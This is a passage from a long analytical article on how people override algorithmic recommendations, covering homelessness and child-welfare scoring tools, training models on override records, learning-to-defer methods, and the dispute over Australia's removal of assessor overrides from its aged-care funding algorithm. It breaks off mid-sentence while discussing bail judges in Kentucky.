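County workers had two ways to challenge a score. They could run an older questionnaire-based assessment or, in rare cases, request priority for the person. But one worker said of the questionnaire that "we're really not supposed to do that", and requesting priority took a lot of effort. The county also withheld how the tool weighed its data, so workers developed their own theories, much as Kawakami and colleagues found among the county's child-protection screeners.

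Some of the homeless participants objected to the tool's purpose. One thought it favoured people who caused problems for others over people who were suffering. A charity worker similarly suspected that hospital stays and jail bookings measured costs to powerful institutions more than harm to the people concerned. Even workers who could override every score would still apply the county's definition of need unless they used overrides to reject it.

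Freer overrides would not help every applicant, because the county can house fewer than half of the people who need housing, and moving one person up the list moves others down. The people who benefit may be those whose caseworkers argue best. One formerly homeless participant said he got housing because he was good at tests like the questionnaire. Affected people also disagree. A charity worker thought a fair tool had to take race into account, while a Black participant who was homeless thought race should not matter.

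A review of American child-welfare algorithms suggests that the complaint about what these tools measure extends beyond one county. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) describes workshops in which families and child-welfare workers objected that such tools judge people by their deficits. In the review's own sample of 50 publications, 52% of the algorithms used parents' risks and needs as inputs, while 22% used children's strengths. Most also left out what caseworkers knew, such as the contents of their case notes.

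### Studying the work before building a tool

In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) asked at the earliest possible stage whether a tool would be useful at all. They studied the small dispatch team that sends critical-care doctors and practitioners to emergencies across Wales by helicopter or car. A clinician and an allocator work 12-hour shifts, monitoring a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and sending a team to about 15 incidents.

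A researcher attended training days and meetings, learned the team's vocabulary, and then watched several shifts, taking notes by hand. Most of the communication was between the two colleagues, and much of it was updates that neither had asked for. An alert that interrupted this exchange could therefore do harm even if it was accurate. The study identified three main decisions in dispatching a team and concluded that the first was the best place for unobtrusive help.

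A rough calculation shows why the place matters. Suppose a tool flagged 14 of the 15 incidents that need a team, but also 5% of the other calls, or about 99. About one flag in eight would be right. The false alarms would take a little attention if a flag only meant "look at this call", but staff would have to override about seven recommendations in eight if it meant "send a helicopter".

This kind of observation falls short of full participatory design because it can leave the people observed with no power over the result. In this case, though, three of the five authors work for the emergency service, and building nothing was still an option.

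### Override features from these projects

The studies of the food charity and the housing tool led to several concrete ideas for helping people challenge a recommendation. Lyons and colleagues add another from work on a system that evaluates psychotherapists.

| Feature | Status | Possible benefit | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several ranked options, with each group's ranking | Built for the food charity | A dispatcher can see where others disagree with her | More to read for each decision |
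| Each group's first choice | Seven participants asked for it | It reveals favourites that the combined vote hides | Groups may press for their own favourite |
| A second assessment | In use for housing, but discouraged | It can help when records are missing | Applicants can learn which answers to give |
| A written account beside the score | Requested for housing | It explains why someone went to hospital or jail | Writing and reading it take time |
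| Training on when to override | Requested for housing | Staff learn the tool's weak points | It requires the county to disclose how the tool works |
| Regular feedback meetings after launch | Requested for housing | They can expose errors that recur | Nothing obliges the county to act |
| A record of disagreement | Proposed for psychotherapists | Later readers can see that the person disputed the result | The disputed result may still stand |

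None of these projects measured whether the features help people override the recommendations they should. A written account has the clearest rationale because it adds facts that the score leaves out. But it could also give weight to a caseworker's passing impression, like the ones that misled most of the bail judges.

### Control over how a model works

People in participatory projects get several things at once, including information, attention from researchers and influence over the tool. In an online experiment, Cheng and Chouldechova isolated a small part of that influence, process control. Some participants helped decide how to train the model by choosing its input factors or its training algorithm. Cheng and Chouldechova also repeated the earlier test of outcome control and tested the two kinds of control together.

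Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing the inputs did not. Giving people both kinds of control worked no better than giving them one. This fits the earlier finding that people want some control but care little about how much.

Oddly, the choice of algorithm had the greater effect, even though most people can judge whether a fact is relevant more easily than whether a training method suits the data. Perhaps choosing an algorithm made people more willing to use the model, whether or not they understood the choice. However, the researchers only partly reproduced the known effect of outcome control, so their finding about inputs also needs to be replicated. Inputs may also matter more for the quality of decisions than for whether people use the model, as the higher profits at the American car-parts chain suggest.

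Directing an AI's work does not necessarily lead people to check it. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, asked 800 online participants to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation. An experienced negotiator helped write the case, and negotiators developed the scoring criteria. One group had only the documents, and another also had a chatbot. Two other groups had an AI that organised its analysis around a framework from a negotiators' manual, with headings such as points the parties agree on. One of these groups received the finished analysis, while the other started with an empty framework and decided what the AI should work on.

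People prepared more thoroughly with either version of the framework than with the ordinary chatbot. Preparation was about equally thorough in the two versions, but people who directed the analysis asked for a wider range of work and found the task less effortful than people who were given a finished analysis. Requests to verify or challenge the AI remained uncommon.

The framework mostly improved the parts of preparation that it covered. It did not help people consider the risks of a proposed package. Professionals who help design a tool can draw attention to what they know is important, but users may then overlook whatever the professionals left out. The participants in this experiment were not recruited as negotiators, and experts might notice such gaps more often.

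### Does taking part make people more careful?

The argument that participation reduces uncritical acceptance is plausible. People who help build a tool learn what it leaves out, which should help them notice when they have relevant information that it lacks. Knowing which inputs the algorithm used seems to have helped the forecasters in Balakrishnan and colleagues' study in this way.

People who have helped to make a tool may feel that it is theirs and be reluctant to find fault with it. Ahani and Trapp (2021), in *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools*, regard this sense of ownership as an advantage. They design such tools, and they advise others to get stakeholders to "embrace" the result by listening closely to them. In one of their examples, a plan to dig wells in Paraguay, they concluded that villagers would abandon a broken well unless the villagers had helped to build it. Adoption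 is a reasonable goal when the tool is good, but people can also adopt a faulty one.

Every participant at the food charity said that the process increased their trust in the algorithm and the organisation, or made both seem fairer. One volunteer at first doubted that an algorithm could help with such complex choices, but came to trust it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how well his models predicted his answers. Yet a model that predicts someone's preferences can still allocate food badly if the preferences are mistaken or the data are wrong. A donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to trust the researchers, which is even weaker evidence that its recommendations are good.

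One volunteer, however, lost trust in the organisation when she saw that the charity's staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most. She still trusted the algorithm but was glad that a person would check it. In the housing study, learning how the tool worked also made some people more doubtful. After going through the comic strips, one service provider said that the tool's validity caused him "great concern". These participants were examining a tool that others had built, so they had no work of their own to defend.

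Both studies recorded what people said about a tool but did not count how many wrong recommendations they accepted. That count matters because participation could improve decisions while making people less careful. Suppose a tool is right in 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and staff accept 90% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. They decide 820 cases correctly and accept 100 wrong recommendations. Staff then help redesign the tool, and it is now right in 85% of cases. They also trust it more, so they accept 95% of its right recommendations and 70% of its wrong ones. They now decide about 853 cases correctly but accept 105 wrong recommendations.

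An agency could test whether helping to design a tool affects which errors staff accept. It would randomly choose some staff to help with the design and give the rest the same tool with a full explanation. Both groups would then judge cases that included known errors. Since both would have the same tool and information, any difference in the errors they accepted would come from having taken part.

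### Token participation

Critics object that institutions often invite people to speak and then do what they had already planned. Kuo and colleagues heard this complaint about the housing tool. The county held a few information sessions and focus groups before the launch, but workers and service providers remembered no follow-up. Service providers had been able to discuss the previous questionnaire's questions at least once a year. One provider thought the county deliberately avoided honest feedback, and a county worker doubted that people outside the county could say anything useful about the algorithm.

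Participation can also be token when people have real influence over a question that someone else has chosen. Kuo and colleagues cite this criticism of methods like the food charity's. The charity's participants could decide how much weight to give poverty relative to distance, but the charity had already decided to introduce an algorithm, and the researchers chose the final list of factors.

The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. But a pantry manager may prefer large deliveries when a family needs food on a particular day. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to recruiting volunteers. They planned to include the families and recruit more people from minorities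 in later work.

Defenders can reply that even limited influence makes a difference. The charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the models showed that many gave similar weight to recipients' needs. That finding could change how the charity recruits drivers even if it never uses the algorithm. The housing study also showed that ordinary people can criticise a technical system. Guided by the comic strips, participants with no training in AI questioned which events the model predicted and named groups that its records would miss.

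Their criticisms came after the tool had been in use for more than two years. Kuo and colleagues warn that by then developers may prefer small changes because they have already invested so much. They recommend using the comic strips before the design is settled. An institution can also show that it takes participation seriously by publishing what people asked for, what it changed and why it rejected the other requests.

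## Can a system learn from its users' corrections?

Staff who use a tool every day can object by overriding its recommendations, and the software can record each override. Design workshops collect objections from only a few dozen people. The algorithm can be retrained on the override records, but they show only what people decided. Someone still has to find out which overrides were right, and which of the recommendations that nobody overrode were wrong.

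### From an override to a changed model

When a supervisor on a child-protection hotline dismisses a report that the software marked for investigation, her click settles what happens to one family. For it to help later families, the software has to store the recommendation, the version of the model that produced it, the data the model used, her decision and her reason. Without the original data, nobody can tell afterwards whether she disagreed with the model or noticed a faulty record. What should happen next depends on the reason:

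| Why she overrode | Who reviews it | What it can become | When she could see the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misread a record | Data staff | A reported fault | Once they repair it |
| She knew a fact the tool lacked | Developers and experienced staff | A new input | After they collect the fact in many cases and retrain the model |
| The agency's policy didn't suit the case | Managers | A new rule or cutoff | Once they approve it |
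| The prediction looked wrong on the same facts | Independent reviewers | A training label | After the next retraining |

A training label is the answer developers give a model as correct for a past case. Using every override as a label can teach the model something false. During Allegheny County's technical fault, screeners investigated many families whose records wrongly showed zeros. A model trained on those decisions could have learned to treat families with empty records as dangerous, and continued to do so after the repair.

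Allegheny's model takes its labels from what later happens to the child, not from the screener's decision. The decision still affects the training data because nobody investigates a dismissed report, an example of the selective labels problem. This effect is slow, since the full outcome of a call received today won't be available for two years.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a "model feedback loop", in which decisions change the data on which developers train the next version of a model. The loop does not occur if every case enters the data regardless of the decision. The algorithm can also influence the decisions. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes systems whose output changes people's behaviour, which then becomes data for refining the same systems.

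Retraining is also no substitute for overrides, because a correction that improves the model next year doesn't help a family whose case went wrong today. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight.

### Why overrides make poor labels

Take 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Users correct 40 of the wrong ones and mistakenly override 30 good ones:

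| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 870 | 60 | 930 |
| Overridden | 30 | 40 | 70 |

If developers treat every final decision as correct, 90 labels will be wrong, 60 because users accepted the algorithm's errors and 30 because users introduced new ones. Copying the algorithm's recommendations would have produced 100 wrong labels, so the users' changes reduce the total by only ten.

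Most of the wrong labels come from users accepting the model's mistakes. The log records an acceptance the same way whether the user checked the recommendation carefully or clicked through it, so 60 mistakes enter the training data as confirmed answers. Training only on the 70 overrides would avoid this, but 30 of those labels (43%) would be wrong.

A model can often learn well from labels with random errors because the errors partly cancel out, but errors that follow a pattern don't. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants reproduced a moderate racial bias in the recommendations almost exactly, so a system retrained on their choices would have learned nearly the same bias.

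### Reviewing a random sample

To find wrong acceptances, reviewers have to check accepted cases as well as overrides. If they checked only the 70 overrides and judged them all correctly, they would fix 30 labels but leave the 60 wrong acceptances in place. Checking a random sample of the accepted cases keeps the work manageable.

In a random 200 of the 930 accepted cases, reviewers would expect to find about 13 errors, which implies about 60 in total. By chance, the estimate could fall anywhere from about 30 to 90, so a small sample gives only a rough error rate. Developers can then train on the 270 reviewed cases alone, counting each sampled acceptance 4.65 times (930 ÷ 200) and each override once. This restores the original ratio of acceptances to overrides without treating any unchecked acceptance as correct, but it leaves far fewer labels to train on.

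Reviewers should not see the recommendation or the user's decision before they judge a case, since either could anchor them. Their verdicts are still only judgements, and for a family that nobody investigated, a reviewer may have little more information than the screener did.

### Using experts' decisions where they agree

Independent review is expensive, and many organisations already hold years of decisions by experienced staff. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose using these decisions selectively. (Maria De-Arteaga also co-wrote the study of Allegheny's technical fault.) The label for each past case is:

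- the expert's decision, if experts would consistently decide such a case the same way
- the observed outcome, in all other cases

Usually only one expert has judged each case, so the researchers have to estimate agreement between experts indirectly. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and pick out the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. But that high probability could reflect one person's habits, for example if a single screener takes most of the night calls.

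The researchers calculate how far each prediction would move if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more, a quantity called an influence function. They keep a case if no expert noticeably influences its prediction, or if the influence is spread over many experts who mostly move the prediction in the same direction.

They tested the method on real emergency patients' vital signs, with simulated decisions by 20 triage experts. The observed outcome was admission to hospital, but some patients needed priority without needing admission. The scores below give the probability that a model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

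| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts' decisions | Trained on the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate except with one group of patients | 0.80 | 0.43–0.55 | 0.86 |
| Half of them turn away all women | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All of them turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All of them turn away all women | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The method works even when experts are often wrong, provided they don't all make the same mistake nearly every time. When they do, it treats their prejudice as knowledge. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the two cannot be told apart from records of decisions. They suggest checking whether the new labels change how often the model selects each group. The gap between the selection rates for men and women changed by 59 percentage points in the last scenario and by 10 to 21 points in the other biased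 ones. However, a large change can also be a justified correction.

In data from Allegheny's hotline, screeners recognised some high-risk cases that a model trained on removals partly missed. Training the model on labels that combined removals with screeners' decisions made it significantly more precise on these cases.

Once a tool is in use, agreement among screeners is harder to interpret, since they may agree only because they all saw the same score. Decisions they made before the tool launched, or without seeing the score, are safer to learn from.

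### Turning private information into an input

The consistency method leaves out decisions that depend on private information. If a screener investigated because of something she heard on the call, a model without access to the call could not predict her decision with 95% certainty, so the method would not count her case as one of agreement. It therefore learns nothing from some of the best-justified overrides.

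To learn from a user's correction, a system needs the fact that prompted it. The sales planner in the earlier example knew about a promotion, but she averaged her forecast with the algorithm's, which halved her adjustment for it. If the algorithm had a field for promotions, it could include their effect in its own forecast, and averaging would do no harm on that product.

The reasons planners record for overriding forecasts can show developers which fields to add, but they are a poor source of data for those fields. A planner who gives a reason only when she overrides doesn't record the promotions she knew about when she accepted a forecast. She also gives her reason after the algorithm has made its forecast. If promotions often appear among the reasons, the software should have planners enter them for every product before it makes a forecast.

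Some reasons that users give for overriding a recommendation should not become inputs to the system. The weaker bail judges, for example, gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and they could have sincerely entered such an address as a reason. Developers can test a proposed input by checking whether it improves predictions on cases that reviewers have judged independently.

### Learning to defer

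Some useful facts will never fit into a database, and people will remain better than the model at some cases. In learning to defer, developers train a model to pass those cases on. A system that abstains whenever it is unsure considers only its own chance of error, while a deferring system also considers the person's. Training tries to minimise:

Average cost = average over all cases of [K × model's error + (1 − K) × (person's error + cost of consulting her)]

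K is 1 when the model keeps a case and 0 when it passes the case on. The best rule sends each case to whoever has the lowest expected loss, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) sets out for a choice among several experts.

A hypothetical workload has 800 routine cases and 200 unusual ones. The model gets 5% of the routine cases and 30% of the unusual ones wrong, while the person gets 15% of both wrong. The model alone makes 100 errors and the person alone makes 150. If the model hands the unusual cases to the person, together they make 70. This prevents 0.15 errors per case handed over, so it is worth doing if that reduction justifies consulting the person. If the person got 35% of the unusual cases wrong, the model should decide them itself, however uncertain its predictions were.

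This objective is difficult to optimise directly. A small change to the model usually doesn't change which cases it keeps or passes on, so the objective's value stays the same and gives training no direction. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed one that is consistent, meaning that minimising it also minimises the original objective. That guarantee assumes a very flexible model. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), later work showed that with a more limited type of model, this surrogate can miss a perfect division of labour even when one exists.

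An agency can add deferral to the prediction tool it already uses. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls this two-stage training and distinguishes it from single-stage training, in which a model learns to predict and defer together.

Override logs are the wrong data for either version because they record what people decided after seeing a recommendation, and developers need to know how well people decide without one. Most of these methods also assume that the person and the model are predicting the same outcome. If that outcome is a child's removal from home, the method counts a screener as wrong for correctly sending help to a child who can safely stay there.

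### Designing recommendations around the response

The deferral objective also assumes that the model's answer is final whenever the model does not defer, but in decision support the person can still override it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, instead choose recommendations that minimise the loss from the final decision, after the person has responded. They assume that in each case the person either follows the recommendation or ignores it and makes their own choice. The best recommendation is then the one that most reduces the loss in cases where the person will follow it.

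An online experiment tested this with 1,083 people, who each made hiring decisions on 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. The algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. A perfectly rational person could get 76% of decisions right using either the job or the personality type alone.

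A conventional "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring every type except A. A "complementary" version assumed that participants would hire engineers anyway, so it considered only the other applicants. Its advice differed only for type E, which it recommended against hiring because most type E applicants who weren't engineers were bad. Three of the five type E applicants overall were good, so this advice was less accurate if participants followed it exactly.

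| Advice | Right if always followed | Participants' decisions that were right | Share of advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76% | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 72% | 81.6% | 25.6% |

Participants did better with the less accurate, complementary advice because a larger share of their overrides were correct. By the earlier override formula, that share was about 69%, compared with about half for the predictive advice. Two other versions, which withheld advice for some types, led to correct decisions 78.8% and 80.1% of the time.

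The complementary design depends on people continuing to override its recommendations. A tired manager who accepted them all would turn away good engineers and do worse than with the predictive version. Participants could see exactly how their algorithm worked, yet 376 of the 961 who received advice got at least one question about it wrong. Among those 376, the differences between algorithms were mostly not significant. The design was also easier to get right in the study than it would be at work, because the researchers knew which facts participants had and which applicants were good.

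For organisations that have only records of unaided decisions, McLaughlin and Spiess derive a rule they call "learning from mistakes". If both kinds of error are equally costly, the algorithm recommends the opposite of a person's usual choice when:

Share of such choices that were wrong ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + κ)

κ (kappa) describes how well people choose when to comply. A κ of 3 means they are at least three times as likely to follow advice when their own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right. With a κ of 1, the algorithm gives advice only if at least half of the choices were wrong, which produces the same recommendations as the deferral approach. With a κ of 3, it gives advice if at least a quarter were wrong.

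In the experiment, 43% of unaided decisions to hire a type A applicant were wrong, so the rule advises against hiring type A only if κ is at least about 1.3. An organisation can't estimate κ from records of unaided decisions. It would have to try different recommendations and observe how people respond.

### What users learn about the algorithm

People may also misjudge when to follow a tool's advice, even after years of using it. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a doctor who decides on biopsies with a machine's advice and tries to work out whether the machine is better than she is. She learns whether a patient was ill only if she orders the biopsy.

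To see how this misleads her, imagine two possible machines. The better one flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and the worse one flags 60% and 20%. The doctor has the better machine but doesn't know it. Of her 1,000 patients, 100 are sick, and at first she trusts the machine and orders a biopsy only for those it flags. Each result should change her odds that she has the better machine by a fixed factor:

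| Patient | Number | Effect on the odds | Does she see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged | 90 | × 1.5 | Yes |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | × 0.5 | Yes |
| Healthy and cleared | 810 | × 1.125 | No |
| Sick and cleared | 10 | × 0.25 | No |

One correct flag and one false alarm together reduce the odds by a quarter, so she gradually loses confidence in a machine she should trust. Most of the evidence in its favour would come from the 810 healthy patients it cleared, but she never tests them.

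As the doctor's confidence in the machine falls, she goes back to ordering biopsies on her own judgement, including for some patients the machine cleared. Many of those patients turn out to be healthy, which restores her confidence, and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the illness is rare enough, she never settles on the truth about the machine's accuracy. With these numbers, that happens when about 16% of patients or fewer are sick.

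The doctor can make the opposite mistake with the worse machine when the illness is common. If half of the 1,000 patients are sick, the worse machine correctly flags 300 people and raises 100 false alarms. She sees three correct flags for every false alarm but doesn't see the 200 sick patients it missed, so her trust grows. She may end up trusting it permanently, though different early results could lead her to the right conclusion. In this example, the mistake is possible when more than about 36% of patients are sick.

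Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* presents the finding as an alternative to the usual explanation of algorithm aversion, which is that people inherently distrust machines. They may instead keep overriding a good algorithm because they lack feedback. The mathematical model shows that this can happen, but not how often. The doctor in the model also learns only from confirmed results, whereas a real doctor might notice that a machine flags suspiciously many patients, or hear later about someone it missed.

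Following up a random sample of cases in which nobody acted would help both users and developers. Doctors would not order biopsies on healthy-looking patients just to test a system, but a hospital could check its later records for a random sample of cleared patients. It could show the results to the patients' doctors, and developers could use them as labels.

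## Who may override, and what does the law require?

A system can learn from its users' corrections only if users are allowed to make them. The Australian government removed that power from the assessors who help decide how much home care older people receive. Under European, British and Californian law, by contrast, whether a person can change an automated result has legal consequences. But even people with a legal right to override may rarely use it because of workload, supervision and fear of blame.

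### Home-care funding in Australia

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for care that lets older people stay in their homes. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have interviewed applicants and recorded their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that includes 11 clinically validated tests. One algorithm then sets the applicant's funding level and another sets their priority for receiving help, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explains. The eight funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

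Formally, an assessment delegate makes the decision. This official has legal authority to approve care and must follow the methods in the aged-care rules. Assessment staff still help prepare a support plan and approve some services, but SocialMag reports that they can do so only within the limits of the software's result.

Assessors had expected more freedom. HelloCare (2026) reports that they had been assured they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom-of-information law, include a notice for assessment staff dated 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. Under the updated manual, assessors could override a result only to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or residential care without ongoing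 home support. They were not to use overrides to move someone from, say, funding level 3 to level 4.

The software still had an override function, but the manual ruled out its most important use. The department called this a clarification, although its talking points for calls to assessment organisations described the permitted circumstances as "now limited". According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, senators learned at a hearing that the decision to remove overrides was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before the notice.

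The legal basis was also hard to find. Senator Paul Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, traced the ban on overrides to page 37 of a software user guide, which cited a rule that did not mention them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later concluded that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. Both can be right, because no rule has to prohibit overrides if the law requires delegates to apply a fixed method and gives them no power to depart from it.

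### The argument for consistency

The department argues that limiting overrides produces consistent and equitable results, which matters because funding is limited. If assessors could change the funding level, two people with the same needs might receive different amounts because one had a more generous assessor or a more persuasive family. Raising 10,000 people by one level, at an average of A$10,000 each, would also cost A$100 million a year. With a fixed budget, other people would have to wait longer or receive less. The evidence on override accuracy partly supports this argument, since most of the bail judges and many of the stocking decisions described earlier made the results worse.

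But an algorithm guarantees only that the same answers lead to the same funding. Assessors may record different answers about the same person, and two people with the same answers may need different amounts of care. The algorithm cannot correct either problem, and if it undervalues a condition such as dementia, it will do so consistently. A shortage of money also does not explain every delay. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story, reports that an MP told parliament the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The aged-care minister blamed providers' limited capacity.

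The department also points out that it built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments, collected in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the incontinence and depression scales, probably because most did not meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors seldom used the cognition tests until the department reminded them partway through the trial.

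The consultants at Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. They said that judging whether the system could work without a human decision-maker was outside their remit, and that it would be prudent to run the system for a period before it affected funding. Their review therefore gives no support for removing the override.

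A more basic limitation is that the data are experts' estimates, based on people's answers, of how much support those people would need. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best way to build such a tool is to find out what care people with different assessments need, then check whether the services they receive lead to good results. No public evidence shows that the department did this. An algorithm built on experts' estimates can at best reproduce their judgement, and assessors who meet the applicants may know facts that the experts didn't.

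### Complaints and reviews

Opposition politician David Batt reports in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* that officials confirmed 989 requests for review in the first five months after the launch, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the previous system. That is about 14 times as many per month. Some of the increase may reflect publicity or the larger number of decisions in a new programme.

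Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests for review. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, people withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on. People are more likely to request a review when they have reason to think there was a mistake, so the error rate across all results may differ from 59%. Mistakes could still be common despite the small number of reviews, since applicants often don't know how the algorithm reached its result and some are too ill or tired to challenge it.

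Complaints show what can go wrong but not how often. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite her extensive needs. Ageing Australia, an association of care providers, said it had over 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers see clients' needs first-hand, but they have a financial interest in higher funding levels. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners called for human oversight, transparency and accessible reviews.

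The Greens, the opposition and independent senator David Pocock backed a bill to restore overrides when an assessor thinks the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. According to Aged Care Insite, assessors could raise a result but not lower it. This one-way power is reasonable if leaving someone without care does much more harm than giving someone too much funding. But it would also increase spending, because assessors could not offset the increases by lowering results that were too generous.

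The bill passed the Senate by early July 2026 despite the government's opposition. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Aged Care Minister Sam Rae responded by promising his own form of human intervention. The Australian Greens' press release *Labor humiliation* describes another Senate vote against the tool the following month. Despite both votes, the Ombudsman found in late October that assessors still lacked the power to override the tool.

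### The Ombudsman's report and what followed

In a report published on 26 October 2026, Ombudsman Iain Anderson found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that the public could not tell how an applicant's answers produced a result. Orange City Life quotes him as saying a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent".

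Anderson also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that miscalculated welfare debts. According to EconoTimes, the first would let people ask for a review, get a plain-language explanation and inspect the rules and algorithms, and the second would create a body to check automated decisions. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

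The Ombudsman did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy or establish how often people received a wrong result, though Orange City Life reports that he considered many results inappropriate. His investigation shows that the department lacked adequate safeguards and explanations, but not whether assessors would set funding levels more accurately than the algorithm.

The report also helps to resolve a dispute over whether the department had trialled the algorithm. Critics said it never had, while the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson said that those trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

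The ombudsman also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian report. This complicates the case for restoring overrides, because an override that depends on clinical judgement is safer if the person making it has clinical training.

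Anderson's ten recommendations included a law to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation route that the government had announced on 16 October. Under this route, assessors refer doubtful results to the department in exceptional circumstances. The government expects reviews to begin in January 2027.

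A delegate with an override could correct a result straight away, while an escalated case has to wait for an official who has probably never met the applicant. But central reviewers see cases from many assessors, so they can apply a common standard and notice recurring faults. They can do this only if assessors refer enough cases, and the term "exceptional circumstances" may discourage assessors from reporting a small error that affects thousands of people.

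In November 2026, the Senate committee examining Support at Home published an interim report with 19 recommendations. The committee called for an immediate legal change to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics. It was originally due to report on 24 November 2026 (Senate Community Affairs References Committee, *Support at Home Program*), but has extended its inquiry to November 2027. Labor senators reserved their position until the final report. The government has separately promised to publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of 2027.

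The department could collect better evidence before choosing between these proposals. It could ask assessors to record the funding level they would have chosen, without changing anyone's funding, and have independent clinicians judge a random sample of cases. This would show how often assessors disagree with the algorithm and how often they are right. The present arrangement gives assessors a reason to exaggerate an applicant's difficulties when they expect the result to be too low. If some do, the department will be refining its algorithm with distorted answers and no record of the disagreement behind them.

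### When people have the power but rarely use it

Restoring the legal power to override would not ensure that assessors used it. Polish job centres once used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The explanations included lack of time and fear of how supervisors would react. Few decision tools are accurate enough to justify assuming that a low override rate means the software was usually right.

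Suppose an assessor handles ten cases a day and doubts two of the recommendations. Accepting a recommendation takes five minutes, while overriding it takes 45, because she has to gather evidence, write a justification and discuss it with a supervisor. Overriding both adds 80 minutes to her day. If her employer measures only how many assessments she completes, her careful work will look like poor performance.

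Long queues increase this pressure. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. Every extra hour spent on one applicant delays the others. An agency that wants staff to question recommendations has to allow time for it in their targets.

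Requiring a supervisor's approval or a written reason for an override draws attention to decisions that reject a recommendation, but not to those that accept one. Kentucky requires bail judges to give a reason for departing from a recommendation, but a few words such as "flight risk" are enough. A reason that short takes little effort to write and gives a later reviewer very little information.

Blame can change decisions even when overriding takes no extra work. Alex Albright examined this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, using a natural experiment in Kentucky, where circumstances created comparable groups without a researcher assigning them. Judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, so she could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk prediction behind it. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient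 bail decisions by 30–40%. If judges would otherwise have been lenient towards 50 out of 100 such defendants, the recommendation would raise that to 65–70.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public can see the error and may blame her. If the algorithm recommended release, she can share the blame. A simple rule captures the idea. The judge releases a defendant when:

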